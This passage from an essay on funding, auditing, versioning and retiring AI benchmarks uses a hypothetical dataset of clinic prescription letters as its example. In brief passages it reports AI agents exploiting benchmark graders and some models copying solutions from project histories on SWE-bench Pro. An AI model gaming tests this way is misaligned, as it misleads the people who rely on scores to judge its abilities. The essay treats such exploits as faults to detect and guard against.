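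A failed rebuild may also mean that the description was vague and the stranger used gentler scans. The entrants should see the rebuilt letters and get one chance to explain the difference. If the description is at fault, the entrants should fix it before they are paid, because hospitals will need it to make versions from their own letters.

### Paying someone to cheat

A dataset can pass both checks and still reward a system that never reads the letters. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) looks for this problem in six benchmarks that test whether models can tell from a picture that a situation is unsafe. It gives a simple statistical program only the image file's properties, and gives models only the written request, without the picture. If either can guess the official label, a high score is weak evidence that a model understood the scene. On one benchmark, the image-size cutoff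 that best separated the labels was 640 pixels on the longest side.

The clinic letters would have the same fault if the builders had saved all the unreadable scans at low resolution. A program could then flag every small file and get full marks on those letters.

Before the award, the funder should pay someone to try to raise the score by cheating. That person gets the harness, the files that entrants or developers will see, and a week to try anything, including grader exploits like those agents have found in other benchmarks. A trick counts if it adds at least 5 points and the gain either disappears on new letters or comes from answers that a pharmacist would mark wrong.

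It would be reasonable to pay the tester $2,000, plus $1,000 for the first trick that works. Without the fee, nobody would want to test a dataset that looked sound. The bonus gives the tester a reason to be thorough, since a quick look would otherwise pay just as well. The entrants shouldn't know who the tester is, because they could offer the tester more than $1,000 to keep quiet.

### Who should judge?

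These checks leave less to the judges' opinions, but someone still has to choose between designs. In a small field, many suitable judges will know the entrants. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI each had authors on 15 of them, and the five most prolific universities and non-profits each had authors on at least 12. A judge may also work for a company whose model will do badly on the dataset.

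Excluding everyone with a connection would leave few judges who understood the subject, so judges could instead declare their employers, their shares in AI companies and their co-authors from the past three years. A judge with a tie to an entrant would not score or discuss that entry. A judge with a tie to a model developer could assess the letters but not choose which models to run. The funder should publish the declarations with the results. It should also hide entrants' names at the design stage, although judges will sometimes recognise the work anyway.

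The funder can also have a conflict of interest. In a statement attached to FrontierMath, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI fully owns the 300 questions it commissioned, while Epoch keeps the right to run its own tests on them and publish the results. If the clinic funder sells software that reads letters, it should have no vote on the awards, and the contract should let the builders publish bad results for its product.

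### Dividing the $300,000

One way to divide the money is to pay at four points, from the first design to a year after release:

| Payment | Total | What it encourages | How people could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten design awards of $5,000 | $50,000 | Ideas from people who can't work unpaid | Entering one idea several times, or taking the money and stopping |
| Four accepted datasets at $40,000 | $160,000 | Finished work that passes the checks | Doing just enough to pass |
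| Error reports and upkeep | $40,000 | Corrections after release | Planting errors for a friend to report |
| Demonstrated use a year later | $50,000 | Clear documentation and help for users | Arranging citations or downloads |

For a design award, a team would submit a short plan and then build a pilot of 30 matched pairs. The funder could pay $1,000 when it chose the plan and $4,000 when the pilot arrived, with one award per team. It would then pick the four best pilots for full development. The other six teams would have been paid for their work, much as in the UK bounty's staged payments.

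A team could build a full dataset for $40,000, though the sum is not generous. If two pharmacists spend ten minutes each on 600 letters and two others spend five minutes each on the poor scans, labelling takes 300 hours, or $18,000 at an assumed $60 an hour. The remaining $22,000 has to cover permissions, collecting and altering the letters, and the human baseline. Few small teams could wait until the end for all the money. Paying $15,000 at the start and $25,000 after the checks would help them, but the funder would risk losing the $15,000 if a team never finished.

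A fixed price gives builders no reason to exceed the minimum. The funder can set the minimum high, but the only reward for exceeding it is the payment for use, which comes a year later, if at all.

The four payments add up to $300,000, which leaves nothing for checking. For each dataset, an audit of 150 letters by two pharmacists at 15 minutes each would cost $4,500, and rebuilding 100 pairs at 45 minutes each would cost another $4,500. The paid cheat would cost up to $3,000 and the model runs perhaps $1,000. That comes to $13,000 a dataset, or $52,000 for all four. A funder who can't add this money should accept three datasets instead of four, because three checked datasets are more useful than four unchecked ones. The $40,000 saved would pay for the checks on all three.

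The upkeep budget is also small. If $16,000 goes to error reports at $100 each, it will pay for 160. The other $24,000 gives each of four datasets $2,000 a year for three years, or about 33 hours of work annually. That is enough to answer reports and correct the key but not to collect many new letters. To discourage planted errors, someone other than the builder should confirm each report, and the builder's colleagues shouldn't be able to claim the reward. Reporters should have to give the letter, the correct dose and the reason, and should lose the right to claim after several careless reports. Otherwise the maintainers will receive more model-written reports than they can check.

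### Do developers use these datasets?

The payment for use is the hardest to earn. Röttger and colleagues looked at the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries on Chatbot Arena in July 2024. Developers reported safety results for 16 of the releases, and for 11 of those they used their own undisclosed data. Across all 29 releases, developers used only 14 open safety datasets, six of them just once. They used TruthfulQA the most, in eight releases, and often presented it as a test of capability.

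Developers used 14 of the 144 datasets, though the comparison is slightly unfair because the review ran until December 2024 and some of the datasets came out after the models. But age doesn't explain the pattern. The five most-used datasets all dated from 2020 or 2022, when there were far fewer to choose from.

More recent evidence supports this. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) found that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks but report less on responsible-AI benchmarks, which cover areas such as safety and fairness. According to AI News, most entries in the report's table of responsible-AI benchmarks are empty, and Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model with results on more than two. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar gap in 100 model cards, the documents developers publish about their models. Technical categories appeared in over 90% of the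 cards, while safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half.

All of this covers only what developers publish. They may use many more datasets privately, so the clinic funder should accept confidential evidence of use. It should also look for use outside the large developers, because a hospital that tests a product on the letters and rejects it has made better use of them than a company that adds another score to a model card.

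Each of the four datasets could earn $12,500 if two organisations with no tie to the builders signed a statement describing a decision they had used it to make. Citations and downloads shouldn't count, because builders can arrange both too easily. Inclusion in a popular collection of tests might count, since other people then run the dataset without having to find it. Röttger and colleagues found 26 open safety datasets in nine such collections, compared with 14 in the model releases.

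This payment favours builders who already know people in hospitals, and a year is a short time for a hospital that buys software every five years. Entrants should not count on the $12,500 to cover their costs. Any money left over could go to upkeep.

### Faults that appear after release

FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro both came from capable organisations, and both needed major corrections after people had relied on them. Epoch AI handled the FrontierMath corrections fairly well. On 11 May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human review, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, and it kept the old version available. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar.

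Still, 19 months had passed since the first release. Epoch had offered bounties for errors from early on, but a bounty works only if people can see the items. Nearly all the problems were private, so few outsiders could have found the mistakes sooner.

Anyone could inspect SWE-bench Pro's public tasks. In February 2026, the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, a forum post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported problems found in an AI-assisted audit of 100 random tasks. The most common problem was tests that barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the tests required a wrong answer because the original programmers had made a mistake that they fixed only later.

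OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reached a similar conclusion in July, estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the whole set). Another review, by five software engineers per task, confirmed 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

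The faults both raise and lower scores, because some tests accept bad solutions and others reject good ones. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

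One commenter on the forum post had audited the full set and estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, but got no reply after reporting this to the maintainers. The clinic funder's upkeep contract should therefore require maintainers to reply to error reports within a fixed time, such as 30 days, even if the reply is that the answer key is right.

### Versions and re-scoring

After a correction, old and new scores don't measure quite the same thing. Epoch AI handles this well by numbering the versions of its SWE-bench Verified runs. In February 2026 it upgraded its harness and token limits, which raised scores significantly, so it moved to version 2.0.0 and retested key models. Its default graph now leaves out earlier results. For small changes that shouldn't affect scores, it changed only the last digit, giving versions 2.0.1, 2.0.2 and 2.0.3.

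The version number should cover the harness as well as the data. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an Epoch analysis in which changing only the software that controls the agent moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

For the clinic letters, the first digit of the version number could change when scores stop being comparable, for instance after the maintainers add letters or replace the text-recognition program. The second could change when they correct the answer key. If they have saved every model's answers, they can rescore them in minutes without paying for new runs, even for models that companies have withdrawn. If they change a letter itself, they need new runs, and they should test a few models on both versions to show how much of any difference in scores comes from the change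 in the test.

Corrections should come in batches, perhaps twice a year, because an answer key that changes every week would make published scores impossible to compare. But a serious fault needs an immediate public warning, like the one Epoch posted in May. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score is especially useful when a company has asked for the correction, because readers can see whether its own model gained more than the others.

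### How long will the test last?

A benchmark may not stay difficult for long. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, at about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported that an agent system had solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%. In September, 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

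The correction explains part of the final jump. Wrong answers in a key lower the highest possible score, which can hide that a test is nearly saturated. Epoch had corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If right answers to those 19 earned no credit, the highest possible score on the old set was about 62%, so the system that scored 48% was closer to the limit than it seemed.

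Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found 29 of them highly saturated, meaning that the test could no longer reliably separate the best five models. They measure this with an index:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of that difference

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and a benchmark scoring 0.7 or more counts as highly saturated. To keep very large tests from dominating, the noise is calculated as if a test with n items had only √n. If the best model gets 94% of 600 letters right and the fifth gets 91%, the index is 0.85 with this method and 0.02 with the full 600 letters. Across the study's 60 benchmarks, using the full number of items left only 18% in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The finding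 that nearly half are saturated is therefore much less certain than the ranking of the benchmarks.

Age and size were most consistently related to saturation. Larger tests continued to distinguish between models for longer, which is a good reason to pay for more letters. Private tests did no better than public ones, but the sample included only four private tests, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

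Nobody appears to have measured whether robustness tests last longer than other tests, and the cases in earlier sections are mixed. ImageNet-A and Hindsight Neglect both became much easier within two years, while Memo Trap still separated models after almost three. A robustness score also reaches its limit once models get nearly everything right in both the ordinary and the altered letters, because there is no drop left to measure.

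The best reason to expect the set of clinic letters to last longer is that natural shifts keep occurring. Clinics buy new scanners, change their templates and prescribe new drugs, so the maintainers can add letters that no model has seen. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a related plan for a public set of 68 maths problems that had no known solution in August 2026. As solutions appear, Epoch can leave out any problem that someone solved before a model's training data ended, and compare all models on the rest. The clinic maintainers could do the same if the letters were dated, but either set will shrink unless somebody pays for new items.

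### When to retire it

Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting the rules for revision and retirement while designing the benchmark. At that point, nobody's reputation depends on it. For the clinic letters, the maintainers could stop ranking models when two half-yearly tests in a row fail to separate the best five and those models lose no more points on altered letters than pharmacists do. The second condition matters because if the best five models all lose 12 points where pharmacists lose 2, the test can't rank them, but hospitals still need to know about the weakness. A separate rule could suspend all scores if a new audit casts doubt on more than 5% of the answer key.

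Retired data can stay online for hospitals that want to check a cheaper system or confirm that a software update hasn't made things worse. But the download page needs a dated notice that leading models have passed the test, or that its answer key is unreliable. Epoch's "Flawed" label on SWE-bench Verified is a simple example. The builders have a reason to delay the notice, so someone else should decide when to post it. The funder could pay for this work by holding back the last $1,000 of each dataset's upkeep money.
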